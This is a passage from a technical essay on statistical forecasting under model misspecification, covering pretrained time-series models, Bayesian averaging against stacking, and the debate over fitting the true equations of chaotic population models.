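|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pretrained, 35 million parameters) | 1.027 | 0.916 |
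| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 1.046 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.929 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.006 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 0.939 |
| Repeat last year's values | 1.306 | 1.306 |

The pretrained models' lead is larger on the short histories, although the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. A likely reason is that the forecaster does not have to estimate any of the models' millions of parameters from those 24 observations. Estimating more parameters from the series at hand makes forecasts less accurate, but the total number in a model can be a poor guide to how many the forecaster estimates that way.

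Pretraining may work much like the guess about β₂, by giving the forecaster an idea of what series usually look like before the data arrive. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that networks trained only on simulated series from ARIMA-like processes can forecast real series better than automatic ARIMA fitted to each series separately. Both methods make similar assumptions about structure, so much of the difference probably comes from how they arrive at the parameters.

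Public benchmarks also favour pretrained models, with some exceptions. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reproduces results from GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, in which each of three pretrained models made better probability forecasts than every statistical method listed. But *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) presents a small model for repeating patterns, fitted to each series separately, that does better than several pretrained models on single-number forecasts across 25 datasets. Its error was 0.678 times that of a rule that repeats the last cycle, compared with 0.791 for Chronos-Bolt, the best pretrained model listed. Chronos-Bolt did better on probability forecasts, with 0.624 against the small model's 0.716.

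A pretrained model's training data may also have included the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer et al., 2025), which Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite, found that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were missing from the training data of all 22 models examined. To avoid this overlap, Ebrahim and El-Kotory also forecast 101 macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error (0.540), but the difference between it and TimesFM-3 (0.607) was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 clearly beat only one method, which was to repeat last year's values.

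### Pretrained models against the true structure

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so they could compare TimesFM-3 with the fitted true model. For the four ARIMA processes, they fitted a model with the correct structure, estimating only the coefficients. This model beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations of process and series length. With 24 observations of the simplest process, its scaled error was 1.351, against 1.417 for TimesFM-3. The effects in these processes were fairly strong, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.7, so they were worth estimating even from short series.

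Leaving out a strong effect also made forecasts much worse for one simulated process. The process had a pronounced yearly cycle and came from the family of models that automatic exponential smoothing searches. Given only 24 months of data, automatic exponential smoothing never chose a seasonal model, and its error was 3.03. Repeating last year's values gave an error of 1.14, and TimesFM-3 had 1.15. Repeating last year's values is an even simpler method, but it keeps the yearly cycle and has nothing to estimate.

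TimesFM-3 also made large errors at longer range. On a growth curve that had already levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps. Its scaled error over those steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value.

Much of automatic ARIMA's difficulty with short series came from having to choose a structure. On 24-observation series from the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, its errors were 10% to 14% larger than those of the forecaster who knew the structure and only had to estimate the coefficients.

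## The case that no true model is available

Ebrahim and El-Kotory could give a forecaster the correct structure because they had simulated the series themselves. Nobody can do that for an economy or an insect population, and many statisticians doubt that a correct structure exists. Their usual slogan, "all models are wrong", can mean that no model matches its system exactly, that nobody could prove that a model did, or that forecasters have no use for the idea of a true model. People often conflate these claims, but someone can accept the first two without accepting the third.

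### What Box argued

The statistician George Box popularized the slogan "all models are wrong." In *Science and Statistics* (1976), he observed that nature contains no exactly normal distributions or exactly straight lines, yet calculations that assume them often match reality closely enough to be useful. Because elaborating a model never makes it correct, he advised scientists to look for simple descriptions and to worry only about errors that matter.

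The longer version of Box's remark, that all models are wrong but some are useful, comes from his 1979 paper on robustness. His example was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is a good approximation for many gases, and it follows from a physical picture of how molecules behave. So Box still saw value in modelling mechanisms. He wanted scientists to ask whether a model is illuminating and useful, and to protect it against the departures from its assumptions that they most fear, such as occasional wild measurements.

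Few statisticians dispute that models are inexact. David Cox complained in 1995 that George Box's slogan, "all models are wrong," is unhelpful, since models are meant to simplify reality. The slogan also does little to help forecasters, who need to know how large a model's structural error is. Eclipse models are wrong in Box's sense, but they predict the length of a total eclipse to within a few seconds.

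### Why nobody can verify a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that even a true model of a natural system would be impossible to verify. They reason that a model guarantees its predictions only if it covers everything that could affect the outcome, which makes the system closed. Suppose a researcher promises to stay at home and work if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere but did not cover every circumstance.

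A groundwater model is open in the same way. Hydrologists measure how easily water flows through rock at a few points, then have to choose values for blocks of rock that may be kilometres across. If the forecast is wrong, the fault may lie in the equations or in one of these extra assumptions, and often nobody can tell which. Oreskes gives a historical example in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. If the Earth orbits the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, the stars should appear to shift over the year. Astronomers looked for the shift and did not find it, and many rejected the theory. The Earth does orbit the Sun, but the astronomers had assumed that the stars were much closer than they are, and their instruments were too crude to detect the shift.

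A successful forecast doesn't prove that a model is true either, because different models can give the same output. In a simple aquifer with fixed water levels at its edges, the steady water level inside depends on the ratio of how fast rain refills the aquifer to how easily water flows through it. A model that doubles both predicts the same water levels, so measured levels fit both models equally well, but in the doubled model a pollutant would travel twice as fast. Two errors can also cancel and make a faulty model look right. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data can make a model more probable but never prove it.

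As Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, this is true of every scientific hypothesis. It is also true of forecasting methods that use no mechanism at all, so it gives no reason to prefer them. A forecaster needs a better average score than the alternatives, and can get one without proving that the model is true. But Oreskes and colleagues also report two problems that should worry forecasters. Hydrologists often fit a model to one part of a record and test it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust it again, and the rest of the record can no longer serve as an independent test. Errors too small to notice over the historical record can also become large over the much longer periods that matter for a nuclear waste store.

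Making a model more realistic does not necessarily help. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which adding processes to a model makes it harder to tell whether a test of the model means anything. She cites a 1973 analysis of ecological models in which adding variables reduced bias but increased uncertainty because each variable added measurement error. This is much like the trade-off between structural error and estimation error.

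Ecologists have disagreed about what testing a model can achieve. Rykiel (1996) cites some who consider validation essential, some who consider it impossible, and others who think a model can only be invalidated.

### Whether forecasters need the idea of a true model

Some statisticians would drop the idea of a true model altogether. Seymour Geisser, following Bruno de Finetti, held that conventional inference about unobservable parameters concerns things that do not exist, and he wanted statisticians to predict observable quantities instead. Dawid similarly denies that there is a data-generating process, and a reply to Hartig and Dormann is titled "The true model myth". On this view, a forecaster issues probabilities, compares them with what happens and keeps the method that scores best, without referring to a true model.

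But an approximation has to approximate something. Anyone who calls the ideal gas law a good approximation is comparing it with the behaviour of real gases. Likewise, structural error is a distance from the data-generating process. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) explains that even large-sample arguments for combining false models have to assume a process that produced the data, although none of the models matches it.

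A sceptic can answer that these arguments need only stable long-run frequencies, which are not a model in the sense of a structure someone could write down and fit. That seems right. Forecasters need a target, but it may be too complicated for anyone to describe.

A model can also leave out detail about a system and still be exactly right about what it describes. The probability of rolling a double six with two fair dice is 1/36, even though the calculation ignores how the dice tumble. In a talk abstract reproduced in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012), the statistician Thad Tarpey promises examples of "correct models that are not true models".

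In the earlier regression example, Y depended on x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.8. The coefficient on x₂ was 0.3 and the noise variance was 1. If the two predictors are jointly normal, the mean of Y given x₁ alone is exactly a straight line with slope β₁ + 0.24, and the variance around it is 1.032. So the model without x₂ is correctly specified for how Y varies with x₁, but only while the correlation stays at 0.8, and it is still misspecified as an account of how Y depends on both predictors.

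A coarse description can also hide what its users need to know. *On Model Selection Criteria for Climate Change Impact Studies* (Cui, Ghanem and Kuffner, 2018) relates annual death rates in US counties to different summaries of daily temperature. In a model with the annual average, each extra degree was associated with 0.82 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, whatever the season. In a model with an average for each quarter, an extra degree was associated with 0.85 fewer deaths in winter and 0.92 more in summer. A health department preparing for hot summers needs the quarterly model, even if the annual model describes annual averages well.

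### What the parameters of a wrong model mean

As data accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate for a misspecified model approaches the pseudo-true parameter, the value that brings the model closest to the data-generating process. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs about the parameter generally concentrate there too. In 1982 Halbert White gave the corresponding theory for maximum likelihood, including how to correct the standard errors.

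A misspecified model can give a badly wrong measure of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster assumes that observations vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, when the real standard deviation is 2. The estimate of the mean still approaches the right value as data accumulate. But the forecaster's 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be, and contain the true mean only about 67% of the time, however much data there are. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews ways to repair such intervals. One is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less, but a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

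The pseudo-true value also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. In *Rejoinder*, Xia and Tong (2011) fitted a simple equation to counts of a laboratory blowfly population taken every two days. One parameter is the share of flies that survive from one count to the next. They estimated it as 0.77 by maximum likelihood, which fitted the equation to predictions one step ahead, and as 0.67 by a method that used predictions at all horizons. Both values are biologically plausible, but only the second fit reproduced the population's regular cycles.

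Du and Smith (2018), in *Parameter Estimation Through Ignorance*, argue that when a model's structure is wrong, its true parameter value is undefined rather than unknown. For example, no value of the constant in Newton's law of gravity gives Mercury's observed orbit, which requires general relativity. They also fitted the logistic map to data from a slightly different equation. The curves of the two equations never differ by more than about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the growth rate that gave the best probability forecasts changed with the forecast horizon and the amount of noise in the observations.

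### Closed, complete and open problems

Forecasters often have several candidate models, and the suitable method depends on how the candidates relate to the truth. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations, writing M for the list of candidates. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines them as follows.

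- In an M-closed problem, one of the candidates is true, but the forecaster does not know which. Someone might be rolling either a fair die or a die with a known bias.
- In an M-complete problem, a true model exists but is not on the list. The forecaster uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain, as an engineer might replace a slow physical simulation with a quick formula.
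- In an M-open problem, the forecaster knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. Most economic and ecological forecasting is like this.

Statisticians do not fully agree on these definitions. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, call a problem M-open only if nobody can conceive of a true model. They think it is inappropriate to assume then that one exists.

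Methods designed to find the true model make sense mainly for M-closed problems, where the true model is among the candidates. In these problems, BIC selects the true model in large samples, but Cui and colleagues show that it can be inconsistent when every candidate is misspecified.

### Bayesian averaging with two false models

Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate model's forecast by the model's probability given the data. This weight is the model's prior probability times the probability of the data under that model, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

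Suppose weather model A always gives rain a probability of 0.2 and model B always gives it 0.8. It actually rains on 55% of days, independently from day to day. A forecaster who starts with equal weights on the two models multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4 after each rainy day and divides them by 4 after each dry day. After 100 days, 55 of them rainy, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

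The average forecast is then nearly the same as B's, with a long-run log loss of 0.847. That is better than A's 0.986 but much worse than the 0.693 from always forecasting 0.5. More data only make the forecaster more confident in B. Yao and colleagues note that in M-complete and M-open problems generally, Bayesian averaging ends up selecting the single model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

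### What a false model's probability means

The forecaster in this example gives B a probability of 99.9999%, although B is false. If one of the two models had to be true, B would be about a million times more probable than A, but that does not help someone who knows that neither is true.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), advise against relying on such probabilities. They treat a model as a set of assumptions whose consequences the statistician works out and tests, for example by comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real record. Model B would produce about 80 rainy days in 100, with a standard deviation of 4, so a record with 55 is more than six standard deviations away. Model A is even further off. The forecaster can see from this test that a better model is needed, but could not learn that from the million-to-one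 odds.

The philosopher Olav Vassend argues in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2019) that these probabilities need a new interpretation, because scientists often study hypotheses they know to be false. A model's probability could instead be read as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of the models on the list. But the usual calculation can give the wrong number for that. Model B is closer to the truth than A if it rains on more than half of days in the long run. Someone who began with no opinion about the frequency of rain and then saw 55 rainy days in 100 should give that a probability of about 84%. The Bayesian weight on B is much higher because the calculation considers only two possible frequencies, 0.2 and 0.8, and the data are far more probable under 0.8.

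### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by the score of the combined forecast. The forecaster leaves out each observation in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. For the log score, the weights are those that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) )

Here wₖ is the weight on model Mₖ, yᵢ is the observation left out and y₋ᵢ is all the others. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

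In the rain example, a weight of w on B gives a combined forecast of 0.2 + 0.6w. When w is about 0.58, the forecast is 0.55 and the log loss is 0.688, the lowest anyone can reach without knowing more about each day.

The example favors stacking because the true frequency lies between the two forecasts. If it rained on 90% of days, stacking would put all its weight on B and do no better than Bayesian averaging. A forecaster could also ignore both models and estimate the frequency of rain directly. Yao and colleagues agree that, ideally, statisticians would build one larger model that contains all the candidates, but this can take a lot of thought and computing.

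In one of the simulations comparing the methods, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1, 2 and so on up to 8. Bayesian averaging settled on the candidate with mean 3, whose log loss exceeds the minimum by 0.08. Weights of about 0.6 on that candidate and 0.4 on the one with mean 4 reduce the excess to about 0.01. No combination can remove it, because a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is slightly wider than either. Stacking had the better log score except in extremely small samples.

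Bayesian averaging also has trouble with near-copies of a model. With 15 observations, as Yao and colleagues added duplicates of the model with mean 4 to the list, Bayesian averaging gave that model more weight and its forecasts got worse. Stacking was unaffected, apart from numerical noise. Bayesian weights can also depend heavily on the prior for a parameter inside a model. Making a nearly flat prior ten times wider hardly changes that model's forecasts, but it divides the model's weight relative to the others by about ten.

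Stacking can give unstable weights when data are limited, because it relies on leave-one-out scores, which Yao and colleagues found unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can also make predictions worse. Le and Clarke consider two models that each use a different one of two unrelated predictors. If the predictors are equally important, stacking gives each model a weight of one half and so predicts only half of the combined effect. Adding the two effects in full would require a weight of 1 on each model.

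### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A forecaster can also skip estimating the weights and weight every model equally. Economists have often found that plain averages do as well as averages with estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis traced it to errors in estimating the weights (*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, 2009).

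In the rain example, equal weights give a forecast of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.693, which is 0.005 above the minimum. Estimating the stacking weights from n days adds about 1/(2n) to the loss, so stacking needs about 100 days of data to match equal weights. The table gives the average log loss over all the records a forecaster might have seen.

| Days of past data | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Equal weights |
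|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.839 | 0.715 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.852 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.689 | 0.693 |

Even with 1,000 days, stacking is ahead by less than 0.005. The difference is also small for squared error. If two forecasts have unrelated errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.2, the best weights give a combined error variance of 0.545, and equal weights give 0.550.

So equal weights are another simple wrong model that forecasts well because it has nothing to estimate. They forecast well when the candidates are about equally good, or when their errors tend to cancel. With the eight normal distributions, most candidates are far from the truth, and equal weights would have an excess log loss of about 0.7, compared with 0.08 for Bayesian averaging.

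### When Bayesian averaging does not settle

In the examples so far, Bayesian averaging at least ends up with the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that it can fail to do so. They simulated data by tossing a coin for each observation. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore always zero.

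Grünwald and van Ommen's candidate models were polynomials of up to degree 50, whose only false assumption was that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The simplest candidate, a constant, includes the correct prediction and is the closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. But with 100 observations, the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In their main experiments, which used many separate predictors instead of powers of x, the weight moved to ever more complicated models as the sample grew. Bayesian averaging did very well when they removed the points at zero, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

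A mixture of models can behave very differently from any model in it. If the candidate curves all pass close to the origin but spread out elsewhere, the average forecast is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single candidate can. This improves the log score, which Bayesian weights are based on. But the curves' wiggles make the predicted mean less accurate, so the squared error rises. That increase doesn't matter to someone who cares only about log loss.

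Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power below 1, as in Jewson's review, and learn the power from the data. In the polynomial example, the power was about 0.4, and predictions became good again. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems in these experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause this kind of failure.

### Posteriors built for prediction

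Stacking combines a short list of models, but a single model with an adjustable parameter is already a list of infinitely many. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to the parameter values of one model. A posterior is the set of weights that a Bayesian gives to those values after seeing the data. The ordinary posterior, Q, is the one that minimises

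(average over θ of the log loss of model θ) + KL(Q‖Π)/n

and the predictively oriented posterior minimises

(log loss of the average forecast) + KL(Q‖Π)/n

Here θ is the parameter, the averages use the weights in Q, and the last term penalizes moving away from the prior Π.

In the rain example, the best weights depend on whether we average the two models' log losses or average their forecasts before computing the loss. With a weight of w on model B, the average of the log losses is 0.847w + 0.986(1 − w), which is lowest when all the weight is on B. The log loss of the average forecast is lowest at w = 0.58. The penalty fades as data accumulate, so the predictively oriented weight on B converges to 0.58.

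McLatchie and colleagues distinguish misspecification that averaging can reduce from misspecification that it cannot. In one of their simulated regressions, a coefficient is randomly either 2 or −2 for each observation. The best single value by least squares is zero, which misses the effect, while an equal mixture of 2 and −2 reproduces the data-generating process. They prove that, in large enough samples and under some technical conditions, their posterior gives better forecasts than the ordinary posterior whenever some mixture beats every single parameter value. If the model is correctly specified, the two posteriors give almost equally good forecasts.

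The weights then need careful interpretation. McLatchie and colleagues describe the weight on a parameter value as reflecting the share of the data that this value describes best. But a weight of 0.58 on B fits equally well whether the chance of rain is 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others or 0.55 every day. The rain record alone cannot distinguish these cases, just as water levels alone could not distinguish the two aquifers.

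Disagreement between the standard Bayesian posterior and the predictively oriented posterior can indicate that a model is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a test based on this disagreement. In its simulations, the two posteriors gave forecasts with a similar spread when the model was correct, but the predictively oriented forecasts were much wider when the model was wrong. The test was less effective for models with many parameters.

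The predictively oriented posterior has been hard to use mainly because it is hard to compute, as nobody can write down a formula for it. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) approximate it with several copies of the parameter, which they score together as one mixture. Standard sampling software can handle this version, and the approximation error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of copies. They tried it on problems in epidemiology, spatial statistics and nuclear physics.

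If no mixture of the model's forecasts matches the data-generating process, some structural error will remain no matter how much data the forecaster collects, and the forecast probabilities will generally be miscalibrated. The guarantees also assume that new observations come from the same process as the old ones.

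## Does the true model fail, or only the way it is fitted? Chaotic populations

The true model of a simulated population is the equation that generated it. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, simulated populations from four equations and fitted the correct equation to each. A method with no equations still forecast better over short horizons. Hartig and Dormann replied in the same journal that the fitting was at fault. If they are right, the result points to a problem with estimation and gives no reason to stop looking for the right model structure.

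### Fitting the right equation

The simplest of the four equations was the logistic map, with two kinds of noise added. Process noise changes the population itself by about 0.5% each generation, while observation noise of about 20% affects only the counts. Fitting this model requires estimating the growth rate r, the habitat's capacity K, the amount of observation noise, and the real population at the time of each count.

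Perretti and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to fit Bayesian models. In its simplest form, the computer starts with a guess for all the unknown quantities and calculates how probable that guess is, given the counts and the prior beliefs. It then makes a small random change, which it keeps if the new values are more probable, and sometimes even if they are less probable, so that it can explore other values. After many thousands of steps, the values it has visited are a sample from the posterior. The researchers ran the equation forward using the most probable parameter values. But the procedure often settled on values far from the ones that had produced the data, and the forecasts were poor.

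Perretti and colleagues also used seven series of counts from laboratory flour beetles. These are weaker evidence about true models because, as Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores (2017) point out in *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*, the standard beetle equations only approximate the insects' life cycle. A bad forecast for real beetles could come from bad parameter values or from the wrong equations.

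### Forecasting from similar stretches of the past

State-space reconstruction gave the best short-term forecasts. The forecaster takes the last few counts, finds the most similar stretches of the same length in the record, and averages the values that came next. To forecast five steps ahead, the forecaster averages the values five steps after each stretch.

Here is an example for a logistic map with r = 3.7 and no noise, using the latest two counts and three similar pairs from earlier in the record.

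| | Pair of counts | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 5 steps later | 7 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 0.759, 0.677 | 0.809 | 0.571 | 0.797 | 0.889 |
| Earlier pair | 0.743, 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.661 | 0.923 | 0.718 |
| Earlier pair | 0.766, 0.663 | 0.826 | 0.531 | 0.725 | 0.717 |
| Forecast (average) | | 0.801 | 0.587 | 0.815 | 0.774 |
| What happens | 0.755, 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.847 | 0.923 |

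The forecast is off by 0.002 one step ahead and by 0.149 seven steps ahead. The error grows because, in a chaotic system, similar stretches of the series diverge over time, as do two runs of the true equation that start from slightly different values.

One count would be enough to forecast a logistic map without noise. But when several species interact, an insect population of a given size may be about to grow or crash, depending on how many parasites there are. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that, under certain conditions, enough past values of one variable can substitute for the unmeasured variables. This is why Perretti and colleagues could forecast a system of several variables from a single series.

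*Prediction in Projection* (2015) notes that the guarantee holds only for an infinitely long, noise-free record of a single system. A short record may contain no similar stretch to copy, and with noisy counts the forecaster may pick the wrong one. The method is "model-free" in that it has no equations for births and deaths, but it still assumes that similar pasts lead to similar futures.

### Why chaos misleads the fit

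Hartig and Dormann trace the bad parameter estimates to chaos. When r is 3.7 and K is 1, the population moves between about 0.26 and 0.92. The standard deviation of its logarithm is roughly 0.38, compared with 0.2 for the observation noise on the same scale.

Over a long series of counts from this population, a flat line fits better than the right equation with a slightly wrong starting population. The flat line assumes that the population stays at its average level and that everything else is counting error. Its typical gap from the log counts is √(0.38² + 0.2²), or about 0.43. If the starting population is slightly off, the right equation with the right growth rate gives a path that has no relation to the real one after about fifteen steps. The fluctuations of both paths then add to the error, and the typical gap is √(0.38² + 0.38² + 0.2²), or about 0.57.

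The right equation would miss the log counts by only 0.2 if the fitting procedure found the right starting population and the right small shocks along the way. But a gap between two paths grows by an average of about 40% a step, or more than ten-million-fold over fifty counts. Almost every starting value therefore fails, as happened when Du and Smith searched through 1,024 of them.

When Hartig and Dormann repeated the original fitting method, they got growth rates too low for chaos. The fitted populations varied too little, so the fit overestimated observation noise to account for the missing variation. In a further experiment they varied the true growth rate between 3.2 and 3.9, and the bias appeared as soon as the populations became chaotic.

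To fix this, they used a method from a 2004 paper by Pisarenko and Sornette. They cut the fifty counts into ten stretches of five and gave each stretch its own unknown starting population. Within a stretch, an error in the starting value grows only about fourfold, so the right growth rate no longer looks worse than a wrong one. The new estimates of r had almost no bias. The fitting was also much faster, because the new method ran for 300,000 iterations, while the original needed five million to give usable results.

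Hartig and Dormann concede that this is not strictly the right likelihood, because it does not account for each stretch beginning one step after the previous one ends. So they obtained better forecasts from the right population equation by fitting it with a deliberately wrong assumption about how the stretches are connected.

### How much the reanalysis proves

With the new fitting method, the forecasts were only a little worse than those from the known true model. Over short horizons, they were more accurate than the model-free forecasts that Perretti and colleagues had published. But Hartig and Dormann did not run the model-free methods themselves, so the two sets of forecasts were for different simulated series.

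They also started every forecast from the true population size, following what Perretti had told them about the original procedure. A field ecologist would have only a count, with a typical error of about 0.13, while the population's standard deviation is about 0.2. An error that large would ruin a forecast within a few steps. The ecologist could use the equation and earlier counts to reduce the error, but not to eliminate it. The comparison is fair only if the model-free forecasts started from equally accurate population sizes.

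Hartig and Dormann also supplied the true amount of process noise, which helped the repaired fit. They tested the remedy only on the logistic map, and conjectured that it would work for the other three equations.

So they have strong evidence that the original method misestimated the growth rate and that a simple change corrects it, but weaker evidence on whether the fitted true model beats state-space reconstruction in a fair comparison. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* (2023) still repeats the original claim that a well-tuned model-free method may outperform even the correct mechanistic model. That can happen when the correct model's parameters have to be estimated.

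### One path or many

At long range, a single path from even the known true model misses by about 1.41 times the population's standard deviation σ, compared with 1.0 for the series mean. How soon the path loses its advantage depends on its correlation ρ with the real population. At a given horizon, the expected squared gap between them is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

So a single path beats the series mean only while ρ is above one half.

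Even from a perfect start, this happens after about a dozen steps, because process noise of 0.5% grows by about 40% a step until it is as large as the population's ordinary fluctuations.

The same arithmetic explains why the wrong growth rates from the original fitting method gave larger errors than the true values at short range but smaller errors at long range. With those rates, the population hardly fluctuates, so the forecasts stay near the mean. Someone who chose a model by its long-range error on single paths would therefore pick the wrong rates, for much the same reason that the original fit did.

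Averaging several paths removes most of this disadvantage. At long range, the average of M paths with different random shocks has variance σ²/M, so the typical error is σ√(1 + 1/M).

| Paths averaged | Long-range error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.005 |
| Series mean | 1.00 |

Over short horizons the paths nearly agree, so averaging them keeps the equation's advantage there.

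### "The true model myth"

Perretti and colleagues called their reply "The true model myth". According to the ecologist Franck Jabot, the phrase refers to the discrepancy between how a real system and the model behave. The original paper made a different objection, which was about equations known to be correct. A logistic model fitted to a population that follows some other rule is misspecified, so its failure is not evidence about how well a true model forecasts.

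The reply is harder to dismiss as a point about fieldwork, where nobody has the true equation. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that George Sugihara's team used state-space reconstruction and sea surface temperatures to forecast the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method did. This was only one year's run, but it was a real forecasting problem, and Hartig and Dormann's remedy would not have produced a true salmon model.

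Jabot defends models with explicit equations on other grounds in *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* (2015). He accepts that such a model can forecast badly, either because chaos biases the parameter estimates or because the equations are wrong. But he argues that ecologists can often detect these problems before forecasting by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real record. If the model passes this check, they can also use simulated data to estimate how uncertain its forecasts are.

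The faulty logistic fits show how such a check could work. Suppose the fitted population stays at a steady level, so that all the variation in the counts is treated as counting error. Counts simulated from that fit would vary in random order, whereas in the real series small populations regularly follow very large ones because of crowding. An ecologist who knew that the counts were accurate to about 20% would also be suspicious of an estimated counting error of 43%.

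Jabot's claim that model-free methods, by contrast, give forecasts of unknown reliability seems too strong. A forecaster can hold back the end of a record and see how well state-space reconstruction predicts it, which measures the method's reliability directly as long as the system stays the same. But this test doesn't explain why a forecast failed, whereas a bad result from a model with equations might lead an ecologist to a biased growth rate or a missing predator.

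### Keeping some of the equations

Ecologists can also keep the equations they trust and use similar stretches of the past for the rest. Hamilton and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example with three variables:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

Here σ, ρ and β are parameters, unrelated to the standard deviation and correlation above. The researchers simulated 500 noisy readings of each variable, covering about 25 oscillations, and forecast roughly one more. In the hybrid model, they replaced the equation for y with a forecast based on y's own past. They kept the equations for x and z, so they only had to estimate σ and β.

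They fitted the equations with a Kalman filter, which goes through the record and adjusts its estimates after each reading. The filter needs starting guesses for the parameters, and they drew these at random around the true values, with a standard deviation of 20%, 50% or 80%. Here are the estimates of σ, whose true value was 10, over 500 simulations.

| Equations used | Spread of starting guesses | Average estimate of σ | Standard deviation of estimates |
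|---|---|---|---|
| x and z only | 80% | 9.77 | 0.75 |
| All three | 80% | 8.03 | 4.81 |
| All three | 50% | 9.84 | 3.06 |
| All three | 20% | 10.06 | 0.95 |

The hybrid made better short-term forecasts of x and z than either the full equations or the model-free method when the starting guesses were poor. The full equations forecast best when the guesses were within about 20%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better, and that model-free methods are most useful when the equations have substantial errors and very uncertain parameters.

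But the Lorenz equations in this test had no structural error. A record of 1,500 readings should be enough to estimate three parameters well, even from a poor first guess, so the full equations probably failed again because of how they were fitted. Dropping an equation helped because the filter then had less to estimate, and because the past readings of y kept the other two variables close to their true paths.

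The flour beetles are a more realistic test, because their equations are only approximate. Three equations track the numbers of larvae, pupae and adults, and account for the beetles eating their own young. Hamilton and colleagues had 21 experimental records, each with 41 counts of every life stage, taken two weeks apart, and used the last four counts as the test. With starting guesses spread by 80%, the errors of the full equations were too large to fit on the published graph, and the model-free method was far better. A hybrid that forecast the larvae from past counts did better than the model-free method for pupae and adults. It did about as well as the full equations with guesses spread by 50%.

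These guesses were centred on values that an earlier study had estimated from the same experiments. An ecologist studying a new species would have no such estimates, so their guesses would usually be poor.

Later hybrids use neural networks in place of similar past stretches. *Forecasting chaotic dynamic using hybrid system* (2025) combines physical information with a neural network and can forecast from measurements of only some of the variables. The hybrid's forecasts still diverge exponentially from the real system, as chaos theory predicts.

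### Fourteen models and 324 epidemics

Simulations can also show what happens when a true model exists but no forecaster has it. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 epidemics and used 14 models to forecast the number of people in hospital. Their simulator, Covasim, tracks a million individuals of different ages and the contacts between them. The mechanistic forecasting models are much simpler. They divide the population into a few groups, such as susceptible, infectious and hospitalised, and treat everyone in a group alike.

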